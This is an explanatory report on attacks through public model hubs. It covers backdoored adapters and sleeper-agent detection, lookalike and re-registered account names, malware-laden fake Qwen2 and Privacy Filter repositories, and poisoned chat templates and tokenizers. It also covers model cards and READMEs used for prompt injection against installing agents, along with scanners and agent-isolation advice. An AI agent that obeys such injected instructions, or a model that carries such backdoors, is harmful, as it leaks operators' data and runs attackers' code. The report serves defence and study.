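LoRA adapters are small enough to screen in bulk. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each base model, it correctly labelled all 100 new adapters as clean or poisoned. But the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the study assumed the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector.

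Such results may not carry over to larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a different detector separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. For the 7-billion-weight version, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues concluded after a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019 that weight analysis was fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger worked better on those models but took far more computing power.

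Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker can construct some kinds of neural network with backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proofs concern attackers who build the weights deliberately. Backdoors learned from poisoned training examples may be easier to find, and one theoretical paper argues that a tester can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn in this way.

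Users who can't rule out a backdoor can still monitor the model for it during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on the same scale. The classifiers achieved this without information about the trigger, but only on models that researchers had built for the purpose. According to the same paper, a specialised form of adversarial training has removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor. If a trustworthy copy of the model exists, replacing the suspect file is safer than cleaning it.

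## Names, model cards and download counts as false signals of trust

A backdoor in the weights or the template harms nobody until someone downloads the file. People choose among millions of models mostly by what the hub's page shows: the name, the model card, the download and like counts, and security scan results. The uploader writes the name and the card, and can inflate the counts.

### Lookalike names

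A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Account names are unique, but different accounts can use the same model name. Redistributors constantly reuse the names of the original models, so a famous model's name under an unfamiliar account looks normal. An attacker can copy the model name exactly and only has to invent a believable account name.

*Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a security tester who had used malicious models in bug-bounty work and simulated attacks, named Hugging Face's organisation accounts as the main reason such attacks were practical. Anyone could create an organisation under any unused name, including the name of a real company that had no account. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* also warned about organisations whose names copied or resembled those of known companies.

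In 2025, Chinese researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, but only 10.4% of these, or about 164, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. They also found 302 lookalikes among 127,011 organisations, with clear malicious intent in 4.8% of them. Most of the 1,574 models were therefore suspect only because of their names, which is to be expected when people often name a fine-tuned model after the original. The survey would also have missed imitations of models outside the top 100, including newly released ones.

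*TypoSmart* (2025) describes a tool that searches for lookalike names in six software registries, including Hugging Face. It produced 70.4% fewer false alarms than earlier work and helped remove 3,658 lookalike packages in one month. A hub could run such a search on every new upload, though someone would still have to separate imitations from legitimate derivatives.

AI agents can get a name wrong even when there is no lookalike to mislead them. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that language models invented the owner's name for 92% of recently trending GitHub repositories.

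### Account names that change hands

Even a model's exact name can lead to the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old full name, and every program that loads the model by that name will download the new owner's files.

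If the original owner deleted the account, its models disappear and programs that need them report an error, which someone may investigate before an attacker takes the name. The danger is greater if the owner first transferred the models to another account, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker later registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirection stops and the programs download the attacker's version without any interruption.

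Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and Google had marked those on Vertex AI as verified for deployment. For each service, the researchers registered the name of a deleted account, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it themselves. This gave them access to the machine that ran the model both times. On Vertex AI, they reached an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the customer's deployment, which could be a starting point for a wider attack.

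They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, some of them well known. They reported no criminal use of the method.

Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not people whose own scripts download models directly from the hub. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained, and recommended pinning a revision. Pinning works well because the revision's identifier depends on the repository's contents and history. An attacker who recreates the account can't recreate the identifier for different files, so the download fails. The researchers also suggested keeping a private copy of important models and searching code for old names, including in comments and default settings.

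### Empty repositories that wait for a release

An attacker can also reserve a plausible name before the real model exists, so that people who search for the model when the developer announces it find the attacker's repository. Mir2k's empty repositories, such as Qwen4-27B, are consistent with this tactic.

Beyond that case, the evidence is thin. In *🚩 Report*, the Hugging Face user olborer complained of an empty repository whose name was similar to a new model's, calling it a simple namesquat. In the forum thread *Bot / Garbage Accounts?*, another user reported a few thousand nearly empty repositories, but the examples had names unlike any known model's, so they look more like spam than preparation for an attack.

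Hugging Face has deleted some empty repositories. In one discussion, *Report*, staff member albertvillanova flagged a repository because it contained no model, then agreed to wait when the owner promised to add one. Waiting was fair to an honest user, since people often create a repository before they upload anything, but an attacker could make the same promise. No public report seems to describe an empty repository that later received a malicious file.

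### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026, Pluto Security described a campaign of 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported the findings for a Russian security news site. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers with Xinference and GPUStack.

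The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, almost 90% of the campaign's total. It contained no neural network. The attack relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code`, which permits a repository's Python code to run, and needed no software flaw. The code installed a miner, a program that uses the computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. The miner posed as a Linux system process, restarted when someone stopped it and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

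Pluto Security discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could escape from a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run models, and take over the host machine. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy was still available under another account.

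These fakes did better than the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, which had 108 downloads. They also seem to have made money. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Its researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This is better evidence of real victims than exists for most malicious models, but the number of infected servers is unknown. The researchers suspect a Chinese-speaking criminal because of comments in the code, the location of the control servers and the hours of activity, but they haven't identified anyone.

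### Popularity that attackers manufacture

On 7 May 2026, a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and that the attacker had almost certainly inflated both figures. On Windows, its Python file installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

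The clearest sign of manipulation is the names of the accounts that liked the repository. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten followed neither pattern. Some of these accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code two weeks earlier.

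The downloads are harder to judge. A script can raise the count, but real people would have seen the repository once it led the trending list, so the fake numbers probably helped to produce some real downloads. Nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many of the 244,000 downloads came from real people.

A campaign of fake game cheats used the same approach on a larger scale. *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (CyberSec24, 2026) reports that JFrog connected 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web applications hosted on the site) to 1,559 GitHub repositories. Some of the GitHub accounts had given each other about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Visitors who expected a game script got a program that steals their data, according to Fadilpašić's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026). The campaign didn't require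 a model, but the same kind of accounts could promote one.

### The model card as a claim

A model card can be wrong about anything, because the uploader writes it and it doesn't have to match the files. The fake Privacy Filter had a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's card, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. A careful reader who followed the link might have felt reassured. HiddenLayer found that the card differed from the original only in telling users to run a file from the repository.

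A link from a model card to the developer's website is no evidence that the developer published the model, since anyone can add one. A link from the developer's website to the model is much better evidence, because an impostor normally can't edit that site. A safer way to find OpenAI's model is therefore to follow the link to the hub from OpenAI's own page.

Benchmark scores are harder to check. A copied card may list accurate scores that belong to a different model. An honest redistributor of a compressed model may also copy scores that the developer measured at full precision, and these may not hold for the compressed version. To check a score, the user has to run the benchmark on the downloaded file. Testing can't confirm a claim that the model is safe, because a backdoored model can pass every safety test that doesn't include its trigger.

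The size of the weights is the easiest claim to check. If the card describes a model with 7 billion weights, the files should take up several gigabytes. If the repository contains only a few kilobytes, the card is false. Anyone who checked the file sizes in qwen2-tiny could have recognised the fake. The check doesn't work against an attacker who includes a real model, as Mir2k did.

A quick look at the code may not help either. The malicious file in the fake Privacy Filter first printed invented training output, and its harmful function had a name that suggested it checked the file's integrity.

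### The model card as instructions

An AI agent asked to find and install a model may read the model card and act on it, so an attacker can use the card for prompt injection. The fake Privacy Filter's instructions were apparently meant for people, but an agent that followed them on a Windows computer would have installed the same malware.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often agents obey instructions in model cards. The closest evidence comes from software projects, which usually keep their documentation in a README file, as model repositories do with model cards. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) added malicious instructions to 500 real README files and tested agents that had to install the software. The experiment covered four families of language models, five programming languages and three positions in the file. The instructions led a commercial agent to leak private data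 in up to 85% of cases, with similar results for every language and position.

The agent's task explains much of this. Installing software usually means running the commands in its README file, so an agent that refused them all would usually fail at the task. It has to work out which commands belong to the installation, which is hard when a malicious step is written to look like part of the setup. An agent installing a model from its card faces the same problem.

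Real attacks have been less successful so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden text on GitHub that people had written for AI systems to read. The researchers replayed 43 real attacks against five current models, with simulated tools and one response per attack. Four models never complied, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight (19%). The attacks worked mostly against agents that sort incoming problem reports, especially when the hidden text imitated the agent's own verdict.

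With only 43 attempts per model, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The two studies also tested different things. The README experiment used instructions written to fit an installation, while many of the GitHub attacks had little to do with the agent's task. The stronger models' resistance to those attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a plausible installation step. Small, fast models are also the cheapest choice for an agent that must read thousands of model cards and other pages.

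Removing HTML comments, which browsers don't display, stopped all of the GitHub attacks but also removed every legitimate hidden instruction. It would not have helped with the fake Privacy Filter, whose harmful instruction was visible.

A model card could also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. An agent that compares models by reading their cards might choose one because its uploader invented high scores or called it the official version. This seems likely, but no one has measured it well for model cards.

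### What each signal proves

| Signal | What it proves | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The account holds this name at present | Lookalike accounts; abandoned names that someone else registered |
| Download count | Programs requested the files this many times | 28,412 downloads of a fake with no neural network |
| Likes | This many accounts clicked the button | 657 of the fake Privacy Filter's 667 likes came from accounts with formulaic names |
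| "No issue" badge | A scanner found nothing that it recognises as dangerous | Hugging Face's scanners missed qwen2-tiny |
| Verified organisation | The organisation controls a particular web domain | The check doesn't cover the organisation's files |

Several good signals together are weaker evidence than they seem, because one attacker can produce most of them. The fake Privacy Filter had a familiar name, a professional model card, a high download count and hundreds of likes, all probably from the same operation. Downloads and likes may also come from an earlier version of the files, as some did in the Mir2k campaign that Düzgün found.

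Verification is harder to fake because it requires control of a web domain, but the user still has to check that the domain is the right one. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face (3.19%) were verified, so at that time a missing verification badge was no reason for suspicion. A badge remains if someone steals the organisation's account, and a verified developer can unknowingly publish a backdoored model.

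## What scanning, signing and safer formats can detect

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with several scanners. Most of them look for code that would run on the user's computer, so they are far more likely to flag a pickle file than a poisoned chat template.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

One of the scanners is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that compares files with known malware. Cisco supplies an updated version with custom detection rules and runs it on public files. It may not scan large weight files if the 2-gigabyte limit that KIberblick reported applies.

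Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes another scanner, which reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. The page warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports only as a best effort.

Security companies provide the rest of the scanning. Protect AI has scanned the hub's models since October 2024, and its *4M Models Scanned* announced four new kinds of check, including one for a type of malicious archive. Code in a model file is often harmless, so JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds to judge whether the code is malicious. VirusTotal (2025) announced a further collaboration in October 2025 and said it was adding several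 pickle scanners to its own service.

These scanners can disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product doesn't, and vice versa.

Qin and colleagues collected the hub's verdicts on 9,544 pickle files from popular, recently created repositories. The hub had rated 5,840 of them safe, labeled 2,998 "caution" and marked 21 unsafe. The remaining 685 (7.2%) had no valid result, including one with 2.6 million downloads a month. Hugging Face says a file without a malware-scan badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed.

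The researchers then inspected by hand all 21 files that the hub had marked "unsafe", its strongest warning, and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, and used a Python function that attackers also use. Because a third of the scanned files have a caution label, users will probably learn to ignore it.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

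Many pickle scanners use a denylist, a list of functions that a model file should not import. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that such lists are always incomplete because they would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. An attacker needs only one unlisted dangerous function. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past existing scanners.

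An allowlist avoids this problem because it rejects anything not on the list. Trail of Bits built one for its scanner, Fickling, from the imports in 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's top repositories. The list includes only functions that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects, or start loading another pickle.

In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, though, because the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the allowlist, and the malicious ones were copies of clean files with an attack inserted.

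By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless files. They explain that its default list permits only a few basic Python types, so they probably didn't use the longer list that Trail of Bits had made for machine learning. A user who runs it with the wrong settings would get the same false alarms.

### DITTO

Both kinds of list classify a function mainly by its name, although the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, examines what the file would do with the function.

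DITTO lets the intended framework, such as PyTorch, open the file, so that it examines the same pickle instructions that the framework would run. It intercepts those instructions and passes them to an imitation of the pickle machine, which builds ordinary lists and tables. When an instruction would import, call or change something sensitive, the imitation only records the step and the earlier steps that led to it.

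DITTO then removes the routine steps, shortening the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, checks whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model.

For example, one YOLO11 model file uses getattr, a function that fetches a named part of an object. Three older scanners flagged the file for this. DITTO found that getattr only fetched a standard part of the detection network, so it cleared the file. In a malicious file, DITTO recorded that a function for running text as code received a piece of the attacker's code, and it flagged the file.

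The researchers compared the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates cover only files that a scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
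| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed no malicious files among those it could process, so DITTO's main advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms. DITTO is slower, but it could scan all 9,544 pickle files from the survey in about 11 hours.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files, but with a sample of this size, its true miss rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 3%. The result also depends on the language model DITTO uses. It classified every file correctly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 of the 92 with GPT-4.1-nano, mostly because that model classified obvious attack demonstrations as safe when they did no real damage.

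Using a language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can add text to a file that misleads the model into classifying the file as safe. DITTO withstood one preliminary test of this kind, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. Of the 20 false alarms in three runs, seven occurred because the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. In the other 13, the model had too little information for a confident verdict.

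### Poisoned templates that passed every scan

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with poisoned templates to test whether the hub would detect them. The antivirus and pickle checks and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog all ran on the uploads, and none raised a warning. The researchers kept a screenshot of the completed scan of one altered Phi-4 model and removed the models from the site.

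The scanners had worked as designed, since nobody had built them to judge the instructions in a template. JFrog scans GGUF files, but its *gguf ssti* describes only templates that run code on the host. It also calls the 2024 llama-cpp-python flaw the only publicly known case, a claim that has been out of date since the SGLang flaw of April 2026.

Hugging Face left open the possibility of changes in future versions of the site when it replied to the researchers in June 2025. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix when the paper came out in 2026, and it is unclear whether either has since changed its position. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November were still online when the findings appeared.

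### Comparing a template with the original

The simplest check is to compare the template with the publisher's own. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their checksums. If the checksums differ, it shows line by line how the templates differ and calculates how similar they are. A company can run this automatically before deploying a model. The comparison doesn't depend on what the added lines mean, so it also finds a backdoor whose wording the attacker has disguised.

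Strict comparison also flags every legitimate change, such as a company's own system prompt or an added safety rule. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider it impractical at scale. It should work well for a company that uses a dozen models, because someone can review each difference once.

A tool on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, compares the prompts that chat templates produce for a fixed set of test conversations. It ignores formatting differences that don't affect the model. But a poisoned template produces the same prompt as the original until the trigger appears, so the tool would miss any trigger that isn't in the test conversations. Comparing the text of the templates avoids this problem.

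### Searching for suspicious patterns

A pattern search can flag a suspicious chat template without an original to compare it with. According to Fogel and colleagues, a template backdoor usually goes through the messages, checks the user's text for a particular phrase and then adds something to the system message. Legitimate templates may do any of these things for good reasons, but they rarely do all of them and also include a command to the model. A search for this combination would have flagged the poisoned files in the researchers' evaluation. An attacker who expects such a search can write the template differently to avoid it.

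*c4nary*, a free tool on PyPI, analyses a chat template's structure without running it. Its developer applied the tool's strictest rules to 137,698 templates, each from a different repository, and they flagged 28. Of these, 24 tried to run code on the host and four manipulated the model's output after a trigger. The developer's review found no false alarms, and all 28 appeared to be tests or research.

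The lack of false alarms is less impressive because the developer had corrected the rules whenever they flagged a harmless model in earlier runs. It also doesn't show how many malicious templates the rules missed. The developer acknowledges that an unusually worded instruction can get past any list of keywords.

C4nary can also check other files for tokenizer rules that rewrite text, settings that stop a model from using certain tokens, invisible characters in model cards, and risky Python files that config.json points to. These checks partly fill the gap that a HiddenLayer researcher described in May, when no free public scanner looked for altered vocabularies. C4nary would probably still miss a swap of two ordinary words.

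### Rebuilding a clean file

Düzgün's gguf-radar inspects the template and layout of a GGUF file without running anything. It finds surplus data, such as the Mir2k trojan, by calculating where the last array of weights ends. Düzgün identified four places in a GGUF file where data can hide. Real malware has used two of them, and laboratory tests have demonstrated the other two.

The tool can then build a new file with the same weights and nothing in those four places. This removes surplus data whatever it contains, so the tool doesn't have to recognise malware first, as an antivirus program does. But a backdoor in the weights survives, because the tool copies them unchanged. The new file also has a different checksum, so it won't match any the publisher has listed.

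Gguf-radar has been public only since 27 November 2026. KIberblick had not tested it and advised readers to read its code and run it in isolation. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends that companies also give the engine a template they have reviewed instead of the one in the file.

### A small error rate and half a million templates

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Düzgün's scan analysed 572,184 templates and led to five malicious models. Suppose another scanner caught all five but wrongly flagged one harmless template in a thousand:

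> false alarms ≈ 0.001 × 572,184 ≈ 572
>
> share of warnings that are correct ≈ 5 / (5 + 572) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the warnings would be wrong. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 48 hours to check them all. The error rate in this example is optimistic, because C4nary's less strict warnings appeared for 0.29% of templates in its developer's tests. That rate would produce about 1,660 warnings here.

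A hub can avoid much of this work by reviewing each distinct template only once. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about 260 hours at five minutes each. After that, the reviewer would have to read only new ones. This doesn't work for weights, because each fine-tuned model has its own.

### What safetensors guarantees

A safer format can rule out some attacks without detecting them. Safetensors rules out the pickle attacks, and its loader also rejects files with surplus data.

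A safetensors file won't load if its list of arrays describes 1,000 bytes of weights but 1,400 bytes follow the list. This prevents an attacker from attaching a program to the end, the way Mir2k did with a GGUF file. Qin and colleagues class both formats as storing data instead of instructions, but engines such as llama.cpp don't check GGUF files for extra bytes.

This check covers only the file's structure, so a safetensors file can pass it while containing a backdoored model or data hidden in the last digits of the weights. The file's descriptive text can also cause harm if another program treats it as a command, as FlexTok did.

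Safetensors also does not protect the other files in the repository, so knowing that a model "uses safetensors" is reassuring only about the weight files.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the files with the list. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, applies this to a whole model, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.

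Hugging Face also lets users sign each change to a repository with GPG, a general-purpose signing tool. It says a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. Mir2k could have validly signed both malicious models. Signatures help only users who know whose key to expect. Those users can detect an impostor, including one who has stolen the developer's hub password but not the signing key.

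A redistributor can sign a compressed model in GGUF format, but the signature doesn't prove that the weights came from the original model. To check that, the user needs a trustworthy record of which files and which program produced the compressed file. SLSA is a standard for such records in ordinary software.

Signing is still uncommon among the models that most people run at home. Fogel and colleagues report that redistributors publish GGUF files without signatures or records of how they made them. Their report gives no count, so some publishers may be exceptions. The PyPI page for c4nary, a security tool that checks file integrity, also lists no provenance record for the tool's release.

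Users can pin a version without the publisher's help. KIberblick recommends recording the exact revision and the file's checksum, giving everyone on a team that same file, and reviewing each new version before switching to it. The protection depends on that review, because someone who pinned a Mir2k model on 27 November would have kept the complete attack.

The table omits signing and pinning because they work the same way for every file. They reveal changes made after a file is signed or pinned, but not harm already in it.

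| File | Scanning on Hugging Face | Stronger protection | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Finds many dangerous imports, with many false alarms | Safetensors, a restricted loader or DITTO | Backdoors in the weights |
| Safetensors weights | Little to find, because the format can't run code | The loader's check for surplus data | Backdoors and data hidden in the numbers |
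| GGUF weights | Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files | Gguf-radar's layout check and rebuild | Backdoors, including those that compression activates |
| config.json and Python files | Gave no warning about November's fake Mistral model | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off; reading the code | Flaws in the loading library |
| Chat template | Missed the hidden instructions in Fogel and colleagues' test | Comparison with the original; a reviewed replacement | Disguised instructions, if the user relies on a pattern search |
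| Tokenizer files | No known check for altered vocabulary entries | Comparison with the original; c4nary for some changes | Swapped words, if there is no original to compare |
| Model card | Does not establish whether the card is true | C4nary for invisible text and suspicious instructions | False claims and plausible installation steps |

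## What an agent that manages other models should distrust

Some AI agents now do much of a machine-learning engineer's work. They search a hub for models and datasets, fine-tune and test what they download, and publish the result. Hugging Face's ML Intern is one. Roucher, who announced its release, says it reads research papers, follows their citations, collects the datasets they mention, starts training jobs and retrains a model that does badly in tests. AutoHF, a simpler program listed on PyPI, takes a short description of a task, finds and ranks suitable datasets, and trains a model.

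An agent that manages other models reads text written by strangers while it holds access keys and can run commands. The instructions for Hugging Face's *ML Intern* tell users to put their keys for Anthropic's models, Hugging Face and GitHub in one settings file. ToolBrain's *ML Intern v2* lists tools that run shell commands, upload and delete files on the Hugging Face hub, and merge other people's proposed changes. In an interactive session, the agent asks for approval before risky operations, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern*. It approves them automatically when a user gives it one instruction and leaves it to work alone.

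In security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its permissions. An uploader on a public hub can't reach a company's servers, but the company's agent can, and it reads what the uploader writes. If the agent then does something harmful, the logs record an action by an authorised agent.

### What the published guidance covers

The main government guide is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Letting an agent open strangers' files on a machine full of production passwords doesn't fit that advice,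 though running it on a separate machine with nothing worth stealing comes much closer.

Separate guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends using weight formats that can't run code, keeping a registry of approved model versions, and treating all web content as untrusted. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also endorsed the guidance. It links this advice to "AI Supply Chain Compromise" in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE.

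*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) lists supply-chain weaknesses among the ten main risks for agents, under the code ASI04. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, this entry covers models, tools and prompts that an agent loads while it is working, including poisoned prompt templates and lookalike names. An inventory made before the agent starts can't include components loaded this way.

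Neither government guide mentions chat templates or tokenizer files, so advice about them has to come from experiments and real attacks. The joint guide warns that ATLAS and the older OWASP list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

### Choosing a model and reading its card

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a small model for sorting customer complaints, fine-tune it on the company's records, and publish a compressed version.

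Popularity is a poor guide for an agent choosing a model. AutoHF ranks datasets by downloads, likes and how complete their descriptions are. A model search using the same rule would have ranked the fake Privacy Filter very highly. A safer agent starts from the operator's registry of approved versions or, if the registry has nothing suitable, from the link on the developer's own website. It should also look up the full account name each time, since language models often invent repository owners.

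The agent then reads the model card, which may give the model's size, licence and languages. It should check each of these claims against the files. It should treat any instruction in the card only as information about what the uploader would like it to do, because the uploader isn't the agent's operator and has no authority over it.

Tests with malicious README files showed that agents don't reliably make this distinction. The risk from model cards is inferred from those tests, though the two cases are similar. The joint guide also notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they probably favor models with persuasive cards too.

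An operator can reduce the danger by separating reading from acting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In the complaints job, a reader with no tools could record the model's size, licence and file format in a form, and a second agent that can run commands would see only that form. If the form accepts only numbers and fixed choices, a command in the model card can't reach the second agent, but a false claim still can, so the second agent has to check the form against the files. This design follows from the guidance, but no published test has measured how well it works with model cards.

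### Downloading and loading without secrets

The agent should pin its chosen revision in every later request. It needs to download the safetensors weights, configuration and tokenizer files, but it can usually skip pickle copies and Python files. It should also compare checksums, although the Australian Signals Directorate points out that these can't detect changes made before publication.

Datasets need the same caution, since the agent will download some for fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the July intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a single processing machine. The attacker then gained deeper access to the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had altered public models. Most of the damage came from the other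 systems the attacker could reach through the first machine.

A cautious operator therefore splits this part of the job between two processes. The first downloads the files without opening them. The second opens them on a machine with no passwords, no internet connection and no route to the company's other servers. Any malicious code that runs there would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

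The process that downloads models may not need an account. Most public models on Hugging Face require no login, and the *Hub Python Library documentation* lists private downloads and uploads as examples of what does. For private models, a read-only access token is enough.

However, a read-only token would not have stopped the fake Llama model that stole its own creator's keys. ThreatRoundup reports that the malicious program contained the attacker's own token, which let it write to the attacker's repository whatever permissions the victim had. Only a network filter that allows downloads from Hugging Face but blocks uploads to it can prevent this. The read-only token is still useful because anyone who steals it can't alter the company's own models.

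The joint guide also recommends credentials that expire when the job is finished. Hugging Face's normal browser login saves a token that expires, but the software renews it automatically as long as someone keeps using it. An agent that works every day would never lose access, so the operator has to issue a separate token for each job and cancel it afterwards.

Isolation also has to continue after the test. Claw Times reports that the malware in the fake Privacy Filter looked for virtual machines (simulated computers), sandboxes and analysis tools, and ThreatRoundup reports that the Mir2k trojan also looked for sandboxes. Such malware can stay inactive during a test and then run on the production server, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a file is safe. An ordinary container may not be enough, because the October campaign of fake Qwen2 models included a script for escaping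 from containers. ThreatRoundup advises people who give a local agent shell access to run it in a disposable virtual machine.

Researchers have tested restricted pickle loading directly, with good results. The case for blocking uploads and removing passwords is instead an inference from how known malware worked, but a strong one, because a program can't steal a password that has been removed.

### Rendering the template and running the model

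A model that loads safely may still have a poisoned template. The operator should store reviewed templates separately from the weights and have the engine use those instead of the downloaded one. If a model has no reviewed template, the agent can fetch the template from the original developer's repository at a fixed revision and ask a person to approve it.

The agent shouldn't review chat templates alone. GPT-4o missed most of the altered templates in the BadTemplate study, and a template from an untrusted source could contain instructions meant to influence whoever inspects it. An ordinary program can compare two templates exactly without following any instructions in them, and the agent can pass the lines that differ to a person. The same comparison works for tokenizer files.

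The new model should have no tools in its first tests. An altered template can add instructions to misuse tools, and an altered tokenizer can add a tool call to the model's output. Without tools, both attacks can produce only text. If the finished model needs tools, then after the tokenizer decodes each call, a separate program should check it against a list of permitted tools and destinations. Checking only the user's request would be too early to catch either attack.

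### Reading the model's output

To test the fine-tuned model, the agent might give it 500 complaints and have a short program compare its answers with the correct categories. The program can count anything other than a permitted category as an error and return only the score. Because the agent doesn't read the answers itself, a malicious one has almost no chance to influence it.

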